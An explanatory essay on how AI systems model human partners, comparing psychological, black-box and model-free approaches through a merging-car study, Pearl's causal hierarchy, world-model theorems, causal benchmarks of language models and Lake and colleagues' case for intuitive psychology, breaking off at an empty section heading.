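# Psychological models versus learning from behaviour alone in AI systems that reason about human partners

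## What does it mean for a machine to model a human partner?

Many AI systems act alongside people. Automated cars share roads with human drivers, robots take objects from people's hands, and software assistants work with a user on the same program. The system has to choose its actions while the person is choosing theirs, and whether it chose well often depends on what the person does next. Here, a human partner is a person whose actions an AI system must predict, interpret or adapt to while the two share a task. This includes people who are not teammates, such as a stranger driving in the next lane.

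Researchers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science disagree about how much an AI system should assume about its human partner. Some start from a psychological model, whose parts represent things in a person's mind, such as goals, beliefs, memory limits or biases. Others let the system learn from recorded behaviour, or from its own trial and error, with few assumptions about minds.

For example, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction), simulated an automated car merging in traffic. The car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes and a human driver coming up behind in the left lane. The automated car can wait for the driver to pass and pull in behind, which takes longer, or it can move across in front, which works only if the driver makes room.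 Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, describe a driver facing a similar question: "If I accelerate, will he yield?"

### Model-free, black-box and psychological models

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers assign to outcomes. For the merging car, its designers might reward forward progress and penalise collisions. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation.

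A model-based system learns a model of how the world changes in response to its actions, then uses it to search for the actions that earn the most reward. A model-free system becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, without representing what will happen after an action. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, compare model-free learning to human habit, which persists even after a person has stopped wanting the outcome, because the outcome plays no part in the choice. Model-free learning has the advantage of picking up only what the task requires, but a model may carry over to situations outside the system's experience.

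A model of a world that contains a person has to include what that person will do. Swamy and colleagues therefore compare three ways to build the merging car.

The model-free car learns its own steering and acceleration directly. It attempts the merge repeatedly in simulation and learns to move across at gaps and speeds that have worked well before. An engineer cannot use the finished policy to find out what the driver would do if the car sped up, because the policy contains no prediction of the driver's behaviour.

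An automated car with a black-box model of a human driver still models that driver. A neural network predicts the driver's next movements from both vehicles' recent movements, their current positions and speeds, and the manoeuvre the automated car is considering. Engineers fit the network to recorded driving, and no part of it represents a goal or a belief. The car then searches for the manoeuvre that earns the most reward, given the predicted responses.

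The remaining design gives the car a theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to them. Swamy and colleagues assume that the driver, too, maximises a reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features: distance from other cars, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. A driver will close the gap if progress carries much more weight than distance from other cars, and brake if the reverse is true. Swamy and colleagues call this a "gray-box" approach because the designers fix the form of the reward, including its features, but learn the weights from data. The car then plans just as it would with the black-box model, so the two designs differ only in how they predict the driver's behaviour.

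In one of the simplest psychological models, a driver pursues a fixed goal. Richer models add a blind spot, a mistaken belief about what the other car is doing, or a limit on how far ahead the driver thinks.

Papers differ in how they use these labels. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, applies "model-free" to deep learning in general, including networks that classify images and involve no reinforcement learning. By that usage a black-box predictor of drivers is also model-free, and writers on human partners often equate the two terms in the same way. Other papers use different names for much the same divide. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a work on AI assistants, contrasts "data-based" with "reward-based" human models, and *Knowing me, knowing you* contrasts theory of mind with "brute-force learning". Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*,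 divide the field into learning approaches and belief approaches. They class inverse reinforcement learning, which Swamy and colleagues use to recover the driver's weights, as a learning approach.

From here on, "model-free" means learning directly which action to take, or which output to give, without an explicit model of the world or the person. A "black-box model" is a predictor of human behaviour fitted to data, with no built-in assumptions about beliefs, goals or reasoning. The distinction matters in practice because engineers can check a black-box model against what people do, and because the model-free car in the driving experiment needed several orders of magnitude more data than the cars that predicted the driver.

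### Priors, bias and variance

A prior is what a system assumes before it sees the data, and a strong prior takes a lot of evidence to overturn. Suppose the automated car must estimate how often drivers in some city yield to a merging vehicle. One version of the car has no prior and uses the share of drivers it has seen yield. Another has a prior equivalent to having already watched ten drivers, eight of whom yielded, and adds its real observations to those. After four real drivers, one of whom yields, the first version estimates the rate at 25%, while the second estimates it at (8 + 1) / (10 + 4), or about 64%.

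Which estimate is better depends on the city. The table gives the typical error of each version (the root mean square error, in percentage points) for a city where 70% of drivers yield and one where 20% do.

| Drivers observed | True yielding rate | Error without a prior | Error with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 23 | 10 |
| 4 | 20% | 20 | 43 |
| 100 | 70% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 20% | 4.0 | 6.6 |

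After four observations in the obliging city, the prior cuts the error by more than half, even though its assumed rate of 80% is not quite right. In the other city, it doubles the error. After a hundred drivers, the prior makes little difference in the obliging city, where it was roughly true, but still increases the error somewhat in the other city, where it was false.

Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and variance measures how much estimates differ from one sample to the next. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. The version without a prior has no bias, but with only four drivers, its estimates vary widely. The prior reduces this variance but pulls every estimate towards 80%, and nearly all of that 43-point error is bias.

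A psychological model is a strong prior on behaviour because it rules out most of what a flexible network could represent, such as drivers steering towards other cars for no reason. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, see this trade-off between a strong prior and flexibility in a 2015 competition to predict people's choices between gambles. Entrants had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and psychological models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning.

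The prior can also be modest. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume only that people act closer to optimally than at random. They start the human model from optimal behaviour, so the scarce human data can be used to learn how people fall short of it rather than how to do the task. Their models needed far less human data and often led to better collaboration.

Designers do not have to write a prior by hand either. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the behaviour of many artificial agents in simple grid worlds. The network learned a strong prior about how such agents behave, and could then predict a new agent's behaviour from a handful of observations. *Knowing me, knowing you* points out that this took very large amounts of training data, so the method still needed a lot of data, but at an earlier stage.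 The agents were also programs, so researchers could generate as much of their behaviour as they needed, which they cannot do with people.

The yielding example makes false priors look less harmful than they can be, because observing a hundred drivers nearly corrects the mistake. More observations don't correct an error in the form of a model in this way. For example, Swamy and colleagues simulated a panicky driver who stops at once if another car comes within two car lengths behind. No weights on distance, progress and the other features reproduce that rule exactly, however many such drivers the car observes. This is called misspecification, meaning that no setting of a model's parameters matches how people really behave. Swamy and colleagues expect psychological models in general to have this problem.

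### Forward and inverse models

Ho and Griffiths distinguish two kinds of model of a person. A forward model predicts actions from mental states. For example, it predicts that a driver who is late and has seen the car's indicator but hates to brake will hold speed. An inverse model infers mental states from actions. If the driver eases off the accelerator just after the indicator comes on, it might infer that the driver has noticed the car and intends to let it in. A system meant to help people needs inverse models in particular, because people want different things and the system can only infer what they want from their behaviour.

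An inverse model can use a forward model to infer which goals and beliefs would have led to an observed action. A black-box model can also predict actions, and Ho and Griffiths discuss neural networks as forward models. But such a network has no variable that represents the driver's goal, so it can't be used to infer that goal from the driver's actions.

The inverse problem is the harder of the two because different mental states can produce the same action. A driver who slows down may be yielding, may be wary of the trucks, or may slow at that spot on every commute out of habit. Gershman and colleagues stress this last possibility. Much human action is habitual, and an observer who treats all actions as efficient steps towards a goal will misread habitual ones.

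Ho and Griffiths say a useful forward model must be accurate, meaning that it predicts well what people do in a given context, and general, meaning that an engineer can apply it in any context where predictions matter. They describe the history of the field as a swing between the two. Expected utility theory holds that people choose the option whose outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, are worth the most to them. It is very general, since anyone who knows what a driver values can use it to predict the driver's behaviour on any road. But people don't actually choose this way, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists began to document in the 1970s. Their work produced a long list of mental shortcuts and biases, which can improve predictions in particular situations but gives little guidance about which shortcut will apply in a new one. Similarly, a black-box model fitted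 to motorway merges may predict poorly when the car turns into a village street.

A model of human behaviour can be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, compared eight models of motorway drivers with recordings from German motorways, then used each model to train an automated car in simulation. One neural network matched the recorded distributions of speed, acceleration and spacing best, yet its own crash rate was 63%. Vehicles that accelerated at random matched the recordings second best, while three rule-based models matched them worst but almost never crashed. This must be partly because a model can produce each speed as often as people do, but at the wrong moments. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a robot that takes objects from a person's hand, and across both tasks, resemblance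 to human data did not consistently predict how well the trained system performed. This suggests judging models by whether they lead to good actions, as well as by accuracy and generality, at least when engineers use them to train other machines.

### Why people are harder to model than objects

Unlike a crate lying in the road, the driver in the left lane reacts to what the automated car does. This makes prediction circular, because the car needs its own plan to predict the driver and needs the prediction to make a plan. The driver may be reasoning about the car in the same way, which leads to a regress of guesses about guesses. Swamy and colleagues stop the regress by assuming that the driver knows the car's plan in advance, which they admit amounts to mind-reading.

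These reactions also make the training data unreliable. Suppose engineers record drivers around a car that always hangs back, and fit a black-box model to the recordings. When the car begins to act on the model's predictions, it gets into situations the recordings do not contain. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Errors then build on one another. Swamy and colleagues note that a predictor with an error rate of ε can accumulate errors in proportion to εT² over T steps. The usual remedy is to collect fresh data while the car acts on its current model, but the car then makes its early mistakes around real people.

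People also form views of the machine. Swamy and colleagues imagine drivers who distrust automated cars, fear that they will brake needlessly, and so push to stay ahead of them. Ho and Griffiths ask engineers to think about inverse models in both directions, since the driver is also inferring what the car is trying to do. Some roboticists already design "legible" motion, which makes a robot's goal easy for an onlooker to recognize. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) requires a good machine partner to understand people and to be understandable to them.

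Some experimental evidence supports taking people's views of the machine into account. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), participants worked on a shared task with different kinds of AI partner. One had learned by playing with copies of itself, another had trained with a model of human behaviour, and a third had trained with a model that also covered what people believe about the AI's intentions. Participants did best with the third kind, by a clear margin over the second.

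## Why does Pearl say that observed data alone are not enough?

Recordings of people's behaviour show how they responded to events, but whatever caused those events may also have affected the responses. The computer scientist Judea Pearl therefore argues that a machine can't learn what its actions will do from recordings alone, however many it has. He made the case in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018) and *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019). In his view, machines also need a causal model, which describes what causes what.

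Pearl complained in 2018 that machine learning worked almost entirely in a "model-free mode". Like Geffner, he uses the term broadly, for any fitting of a function to data, so his criticism applies mostly to black-box models of people and less to a model-free learner that acts and sees the results.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Take an assistant that can offer help to people working on a task.

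Questions of association are about how seeing one thing should change beliefs about another, such as what share of the people who received an offer finished the task. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that x is observed. Such questions can be answered directly from recordings, and he accepts that deep learning is very good at this kind of estimation.

An intervention means setting a variable by acting on it, rather than observing the value it happens to take. For example, we might ask what share of people would finish if the assistant offered help to everyone. This is written P(y | do(x)), where x is offering help and y is finishing. Pearl's own example is a shop that is considering doubling a price. Its sales data may include earlier price rises, but customers may have chosen differently then because market conditions were different. An experiment can answer this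 kind of question, and so can recorded data combined with the right causal assumptions.

Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if a person received no offer and gave up, would they have finished if they had received one? Pearl writes P(yₓ | x′, y′) for the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred. People ask such questions when they explain a failure or assign blame. Experiments can't answer them in general, because nobody can observe the same person in the same situation both with and without the offer.

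A model that can answer counterfactual questions can answer the other two kinds as well, but the reverse is not true.

### An offer of help that seems to do harm

Suppose the assistant has worked with 200 people, half of whom were struggling, and has mostly offered help to those who were.

| | Offered help | Of these, finished | Not offered help | Of these, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
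| Others | 20 | 19 (95%) | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 67 (67%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |

People who received an offer of help finished 67% of the time, compared with 80% of those who did not. A black-box model that predicts finishing from offers alone would predict both rates correctly, and an assistant that used it to choose actions would stop offering help. Yet people with an offer finished more often both among those who were struggling, by 20 points, and among the others, by 5 points. The offers look harmful because they went mostly to people who were likely to fail anyway.

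To estimate the effect of an offer, Pearl averages the rates within each group and weights each group by its share of the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is whether the person is struggling. If everyone received an offer, the expected finishing rate would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%. If no one did, it would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%. The misleading 67% comes from weighting the 60% and 95% by each group's share of the people who received offers (80% and 20%) instead of its share of everyone.

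The calculation assumes that struggling came first and affected both the offer and the result, and that nothing unrecorded did the same. The table cannot confirm this. The assistant might instead have made its offers at random and interrupted people, so that 80 of the 100 people who received an offer began to struggle, compared with 20 of the 100 who did not receive one. The table would look exactly the same, but offers would now do harm partly by making people struggle, and adjusting for struggling would hide that harm. The true effect would be the raw difference, a loss of 13 points. Timestamps could rule out this possibility, but not an unrecorded cause, such as a close deadline, that affects both who gets an offer and who finishes.

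Pearl acknowledges this dependence on assumptions. He warns that if two causal structures fit the data equally well, an analyst who assumes the wrong one may make substantial errors.

Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose an experiment confirms that 40% of struggling people finish without an offer of help and 60% finish with one. The assistant wants to know the chance that an offer would have helped someone who failed without one. Out of every 100 people, 60 would fail without an offer. If offers never hurt anyone, they help 20 of those 60 finish, so the chance is one in three. But the experiment would show the same rates if offers helped all 60 finish and caused the 40 who would have finished without one to fail. In that case, the chance would be 100%.

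### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved that gaps like these are typical. They describe a system with a structural causal model, which consists of observed variables, a function for each one that sets its value from the others and from unobserved background factors, and a probability distribution over those factors. An intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant. In the assistant's case, do(offer) removes the link from struggling to the offer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anyone who knew the full model could answer questions at all three levels, but researchers usually have only some of the data it generates.

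The three levels of questions are, from lowest to highest, association, intervention and counterfactuals. For a true model M, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that gives the same answers as M to all questions at the lower level also does so at the higher level. Data from the lower level would then be enough to answer every question at the higher one. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of a collapse.

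The result is even stronger between association and intervention, where a collapse never happens. For every model M, there is another model N that agrees with M on all observational probabilities but not on all interventional ones (M ∼₁ N but not M ∼₂ N). The two stories about the assistant are such a pair. They produce the same records, but P(finish | do(offer)) is 77.5% in one and 67% in the other.

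Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the data mislead in the opposite direction. Of the patients who took a drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not take it. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The doctors had been prescribing it mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, whom it helped. A machine that learned from their records that the drug works, and then gave it to everyone, would kill patients from whom the doctors had rightly withheld it. Systems that learn from recordings of skilled people run the same risk, because those people often act on information that the recordings leave out.

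The theorem applies when the researcher assumes almost nothing beyond the data. Partial knowledge, such as knowing that the struggling came before the offer, can make it possible to draw higher-level conclusions from lower-level data. Bareinboim and colleagues also note that, under fairly mild assumptions, algorithms can often recover parts of the causal structure from recordings. Neural networks also have built-in tendencies, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that in many real tasks these may be enough for good decisions without any causal knowledge. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee that observed data are enough, but a black-box model may still be right in a particular case.

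### From causal models to psychological ones

Pearl's argument is not specific to people. His formula works the same way whether z is a state of mind or a count of typing errors. A neural network could estimate the four finishing rates in the table, and the designer would only need to know that struggling affects both offers and results. This would be a causal model with a black box inside it, and its only psychological content would be the word "struggling".

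Pearl also grants that the limits he describes do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions are secondary. A system that forecasts who will finish but never acts on the forecast does not need a causal model. As a historical example, he writes in the 2018 paper that Babylonian astronomers used black-box methods to predict the sky more accurately than their Greek rivals, but that the Greek habit of speculative modelling led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the earth.

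An argument for causal models supports psychological ones only if goals, beliefs and other mental states are the parts of the mechanism that stay the same when the situation changes. Suppose the assistant's designers add a new kind of offer, a hint in place of a full solution. A diagram that links the old offers to finishing can't predict the effect of a hint, because nobody has received one yet. A model in which some people want to be done quickly and others want to learn predicts who will welcome a hint, and it will be right if it has people's wants right. Pearl does not claim in either paper that mental states are stable in this way, while Brenden Lake and colleagues, who also call for causal models, do argue for building in some psychology.

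If mental states are part of the mechanism, the problem of the two rival models comes back, because no one can observe those states. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs by watching it. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever its internal causal model rates as best, and that this model is right about the effects of the agent's actions in familiar conditions. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows all its choices and their results. Then some patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen. In one, treatment A succeeds 80% of the time under the new conditions and treatment B 20%. In the other, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%, so the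 observer can't tell which treatment the agent will choose.

An observer can sometimes rule out at least one choice an agent might make under new conditions. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact criterion for when this is possible, and it is more likely to be met if the new conditions were already common in the old data. They write about AI agents, but the mathematics requires only that behaviour fit some causal model, so it should cover a person who chooses well by their own standards. People often don't, which can only make the inference harder. These limits on inference are a reason to add psychological assumptions to an inverse model of a human partner. They also mean that false assumptions can fit all the behaviour seen so far and fail when the situation changes.

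### Systems that act and see the results

Instead of learning from recordings, an assistant could flip a coin to decide whether to make each offer. After 100 people with an offer and 100 without, it would get the sign of the effect right about 98% of the time, with no causal diagram and no theory of what struggling is. Randomising makes offers independent of whether people are struggling, so the two groups can be compared directly. Pearl allows for this when he writes that AI planners gain interventional knowledge by trying out their actions, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention.

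This is probably the most important limit on Pearl's argument for systems with human partners, since such systems act on people all the time. But an assistant that runs an experiment learns only about the offers it tries, and half the people who need help go without it in the meantime. There are also many options to test, since ten kinds of help, each on or off, make 1,024 combinations.

Pearl made a similar point in an interview quoted in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, where he put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a program that has compared two chess moves over many games can infer nothing about a third move it hasn't tried, or about the effect of combining two actions it has only tried separately. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the neural networks in chess programs evaluate new positions well by using regularities that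 hold throughout chess. Whether people's reactions to tried and untried offers share such regularities is an empirical question, and a psychological model is one guess at what they are.

### Must a capable agent learn a model anyway?

Some theorists have asked whether an agent could become generally competent without any model of its world. Richens and Everitt considered an agent that makes a single decision after seeing part of its environment. The environment can change through interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, and the agent knows which change has occurred. They proved that, for almost all problems of this kind, the agent's best decisions under every mixture of such changes determine the full causal structure behind its success, including the probabilities. Their method varies the proportions of the mixture until the agent switches decisions, then uses the switching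 points to work out the probabilities. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the resulting model is slightly inaccurate. Conversely, a good causal model is enough for good decisions.

Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that the decision does not change the things that determine success, as when a program labels an image. An offer of help works by changing what the person does, so the theorem does not strictly cover the assistant, although they expect it to extend to such cases.

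Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did cover agents that change their surroundings. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps and achieves each with a probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Suppose an action leads from one state to another with probability P. Then anyone with access to the agent's policy can estimate P from it, with an error of at most

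√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In outline, the method makes the agent choose between two results of repeating an action many times, such as "at most six successes in ten" or "more than six". The threshold at which it changes its choice shows how often it expects the action to work. If the action actually works 60% of the time and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the estimate could be off by 24 percentage points for goals of 10 steps, but by only 7 points for goals of 100 steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of an action can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. An assistant that aims only at the user's next response might therefore need no model at all.

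Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This still allows model-free training, because their result concerns the information in the finished policy, not how the policy was produced. They treat the result as a reason to build explicitly model-based systems. Someone who prefers black boxes could just as well find it reassuring, since any training that succeeds on enough long and varied goals will have produced the model.

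The theorems also leave open what kind of model the agent learns. The model in the 2025 proof is a table of probabilities for moving between states that the agent can fully observe, but an agent cannot fully observe a person's state of mind. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extended the results to agents that see only part of their surroundings, choose partly at random and do well on average instead of on every task. Such an agent must keep a memory that distinguishes histories with different futures, but only where its tasks depend on the difference. An assistant judged on finishing rates has to distinguish people who will finish with help from those who won't. It needs to distinguish confusion from boredom only if a task depends on it. Nayebi also proved that even perfect performance on these tests does not, in general, settle counterfactual questions.

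The theorems do not remove the limit Pearl describes because, as Richens and Everitt point out, an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. The theorems show what a widely competent agent must have learned, but the case for building in psychological assumptions depends on whether an agent can learn this from data and experiments in a reasonable time. The answer may vary with the kind of change the system faces. Richens and colleagues show that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If that carries over to human partners, an assistant should need less causal knowledge to take on new tasks with the same users than to work with new kinds of user.

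### What language models pick up from text

Pearl has since changed his mind about part of this. In the Amstat News (2023) interview, he said that the restrictions of his hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Text may carry information about interventions and counterfactuals. He told Communications of the ACM that language models learn from authors who already have causal models of the world. For example, a customer who writes "I cancelled because they doubled the price" reports an intervention and gives a reason. The causal hierarchy theorem still stands, because the training data already contained the higher-level information.

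Recent tests suggest that language models use this inheritance unevenly. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe models that do well on reasoning benchmarks but are brittle on counterfactual questions. They devised a check on whether a model handles interventions and counterfactuals consistently. Discarding answers that failed this check improved performance on reasoning tasks.

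In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also find things out for themselves. When questions named the cause and effect to compare and models could request data, nine of 17 models answered at least 96% correctly in their best set-up. In other tasks, models had up to 15 experiments to repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse, that had about 25 controls and misleading correlations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, finding a working repair in 53% of cases. It also explained the cause correctly in 43%, compared with 17% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best at the questions that named the cause and effect, but almost never managed a repair.

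A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, and then tested them, repaired 51%. Correlations were thus useful for deciding what to try, as long as an experiment then checked the choice. When a system had two independent causes of failure, no model repaired more than 6% of cases. Some of the trouble came from poor record-keeping. GPT-6 Astra's score for repair and explanation together rose from 41% to 56% when Chen and colleagues let it see its full history instead of only its own notes. They also assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so that models could not work out the answer from knowledge they had learned from text. An assistant working with people would have far more of that knowledge to use, because so much of what people write is about why they and others do things.

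## What did Lake and colleagues say machines should know about minds?

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and two colleagues proposed that machines need the basic understanding of objects and people that infants show before they can talk. This went further than Pearl's argument for causal models, which applies equally to people and prices, by specifying what some of a machine's models should be about. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper in 2017 with 27 commentaries, including one from DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory whose game-playing program the paper had criticised.

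Lake and colleagues contrast pattern recognition with model building. Pattern recognition means finding features that predict a label or a reward across many examples. Model building means working out what could have produced the observations, then using that account to explain them, to imagine what else might have happened and to plan. They think people learn mainly by building models.

In their view, these models should be causal, meaning that they at least roughly resemble the process that generates the data. They should also rest on intuitive theories of physics and psychology. By two months, for example, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths and not to vanish or pass through one another. Two further ingredients explain how people build models so quickly. Compositionality means building new ideas from familiar parts, as when someone sees an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels,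 a platform and handlebars. Learning to learn means that practice on earlier tasks makes related new ones faster to learn.

Lake and colleagues write about machines that learn as people do, and they say their paper has little bearing on AI that isn't meant to learn that way. But a machine that thinks quite differently from people could still need a good model of its human partner. Intuitive psychology is the most important ingredient for building such a model.

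Lake and colleagues argue that intelligence needs models and that having them reduces the data needed for learning. The debate over the paper mixes these two claims with a third, that designers must build the models in. Lake and colleagues call themselves agnostic about whether a machine should start with its models or learn them.

### Handwritten characters and Frostbite

A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting. They can also draw new versions, split it into pen strokes and invent other letters that would suit the same alphabet. By 2016, the best neural networks read handwritten digits almost as accurately as people, with an error rate of 0.2%. But they trained on about 6,000 examples of each digit and learned only to read them.

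Lake and two other researchers had already built a program, Bayesian Program Learning, to close this gap. It represents each letter as a short procedure for drawing it, made of strokes that are each made of simpler movements. Given an image of a letter, it infers which procedure probably produced the image. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it recognised new letters from one example as well as people did. The best networks with the same training were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. With six times as much training, they still made two to three times as many errors as people.

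This is good evidence that a machine with a suitable model needs less data to learn. It is weaker evidence about where the model has to come from, because the researchers themselves supplied the idea of strokes. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn this structure, and that a human-like machine ought to learn it too.

Their other test case is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, collects fish for extra points, avoids birds and bears, and has to reach the finished igloo before time runs out. DeepMind had trained a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, to play 49 Atari games. DQN was model-free, learning from the pixels and the score which actions led to more points. It matched or beat a professional games player on 29 of the games but did badly at Frostbite.

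| Player | Time spent playing Frostbite | Score as a share of the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional player | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Original DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| Improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| Improved DQN | 116 hours | 19% |
| Improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| Tomer Ullman, an author | 15 minutes | 180% |
| Joshua Tenenbaum, an author | up to 20 minutes | 155% |

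The last two rows come from an informal experiment. Ullman and Tenenbaum first watched an expert play for two minutes, and the table gives each one's last reported session, whereas the professional's score is an average over 30. They were also not typical beginners, because they were writing a paper about the game. Even so, the improved DQN had learned very little in its first two hours, since random play scores about 1.5% of the professional's total.

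One could object that people come to Frostbite already knowing about ice, birds and video games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree, and say this difference is their point. People never start from scratch, so anyone who wants a machine to learn as fast as people do has to find out what people start with.

Lake and colleagues also think that people learn something more flexible than DQN does. Someone who can play Frostbite can switch at once to getting as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or to beating a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. DQN would need retraining, because its policy combines how the game works with the goal it was trained on. A model represents how the game works separately from the goal. The same separation helps in predicting a human partner, whose goals may change while their knowledge of the task stays the same.

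### Goals and beliefs or surface cues?

Infants can tell agents from objects before they can speak, partly from simple signs such as eyes or movement that starts without a push. They expect agents to have goals, to pursue those goals efficiently and to respond to one another. At around three months, they begin to distinguish characters that hinder others from neutral ones, and later they also distinguish helpful characters. Lake and colleagues report that psychologists broadly agree about these expectations but agree less about whether infants have any notion of a mental state.

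The rival explanation is that infants only pick up on surface cues. Suppose one character, A, is moving towards a box, and another, B, gets in the way. Infants and adults tend to see B as hindering A. They could reach the same judgement by following a simple rule, which is to think badly of any agent that stops another from completing its path.

But the rule fails when the story changes slightly. If A is already known to be a villain, blocking A may be a good thing to do. If the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know, B is protecting A. If A does know and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. Each change requires another exception. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the box is dangerous and whether A knows it, produce 16 possible situations.

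Lake and colleagues prefer a model in which agents have beliefs and goals and choose efficient ways to achieve those goals. It can serve as both a forward and an inverse model. Changing the values of the same few variables produces all the versions of the story. The model can also contain itself, since A may have beliefs about B's goals, and B about A's beliefs. Intuitive physics doesn't require this, because physical objects have no beliefs.

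A network with enough examples could learn very many cues and their exceptions, so the box story does not refute the rival explanation. Lake and colleagues accept that deep learning would probably succeed if people understand others through cues alone. They also allow that, with a tremendous amount of training, a network might approximate an infant's judgments without learning anything general about goals, but they expect such a network to fail when the setting, the goals or the beliefs change. This was a conjecture in 2016 because, by their account, no one had yet applied deep networks to such problems.

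Lake and colleagues' most practical argument is that intuitive psychology reduces the data a learner needs by letting it use other people's experience as evidence. Someone who watches an expert at the video game Frostbite avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without ever hitting one. The inference works only if the observer assumes that the expert knows something about birds and wants to stay alive. A learner that doesn't assume this has to touch the birds to find out, or copy the expert's movements without knowing what they were for.

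Lake and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. They say perfect autonomous driving requires intuitive psychology, because a car could predict pedestrians better if it could tell whether they had noticed the traffic or were chasing a ball. They expect this to matter most in unusual places, such as odd construction zones, where there is little relevant training data. They report no driving experiment to support these claims.

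Some commentators thought the proposal credited people with too much theory. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compared human knowledge to case law, a collection of reusable fragments with no overall framework. Lake and colleagues replied that an intuitive theory can be shallow and still be useful. To predict what someone will do, an observer doesn't need to represent every mental step in planning it. Engineers may therefore need only a rough psychological model for many tasks.

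Other commentators, Jennifer Clegg and Kathleen Corriveau, noted that children in different cultures begin to pass false-belief tests, which ask what a misinformed person will think or do, at different ages. Lake and colleagues replied that the details vary between cultures, but that cultures share a core in which desire, reasoning and necessity drive people's behaviour. If so, a machine should have strong priors about that core, but it would have to learn what a Roman emperor or a French peasant would want in a given situation.

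### Habit and planning in the brain

Lake and colleagues do not dismiss model-free learning, because the brain seems to use it. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine fire roughly in line with the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the one it expected. Model-free algorithms use the same quantity to update their estimates of how good an action is. Model-free learning fits what animals do in simple tasks, such as learning which of two signals comes before food.

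There is also considerable evidence for a model-based system, which builds a map of the environment and uses it to plan. Planning can adapt to new goals but is slow. As people repeat a task, they appear to shift from planning to habit, and Lake and colleagues suggest that the brain may be giving up flexibility to gain speed. The two systems may also cooperate. The model-based system could generate imagined experience for the model-free one to learn from, perhaps during sleep or quiet rest, so that a plan someone once had to think through becomes automatic.

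Lake and colleagues take this as a design for machines, in which fast learned responses support a slower system of models. It is also relevant to what a model of a human partner should contain. Gershman, a co-author, argued this with other colleagues in the work on habits described earlier.

### Should designers build the models in?

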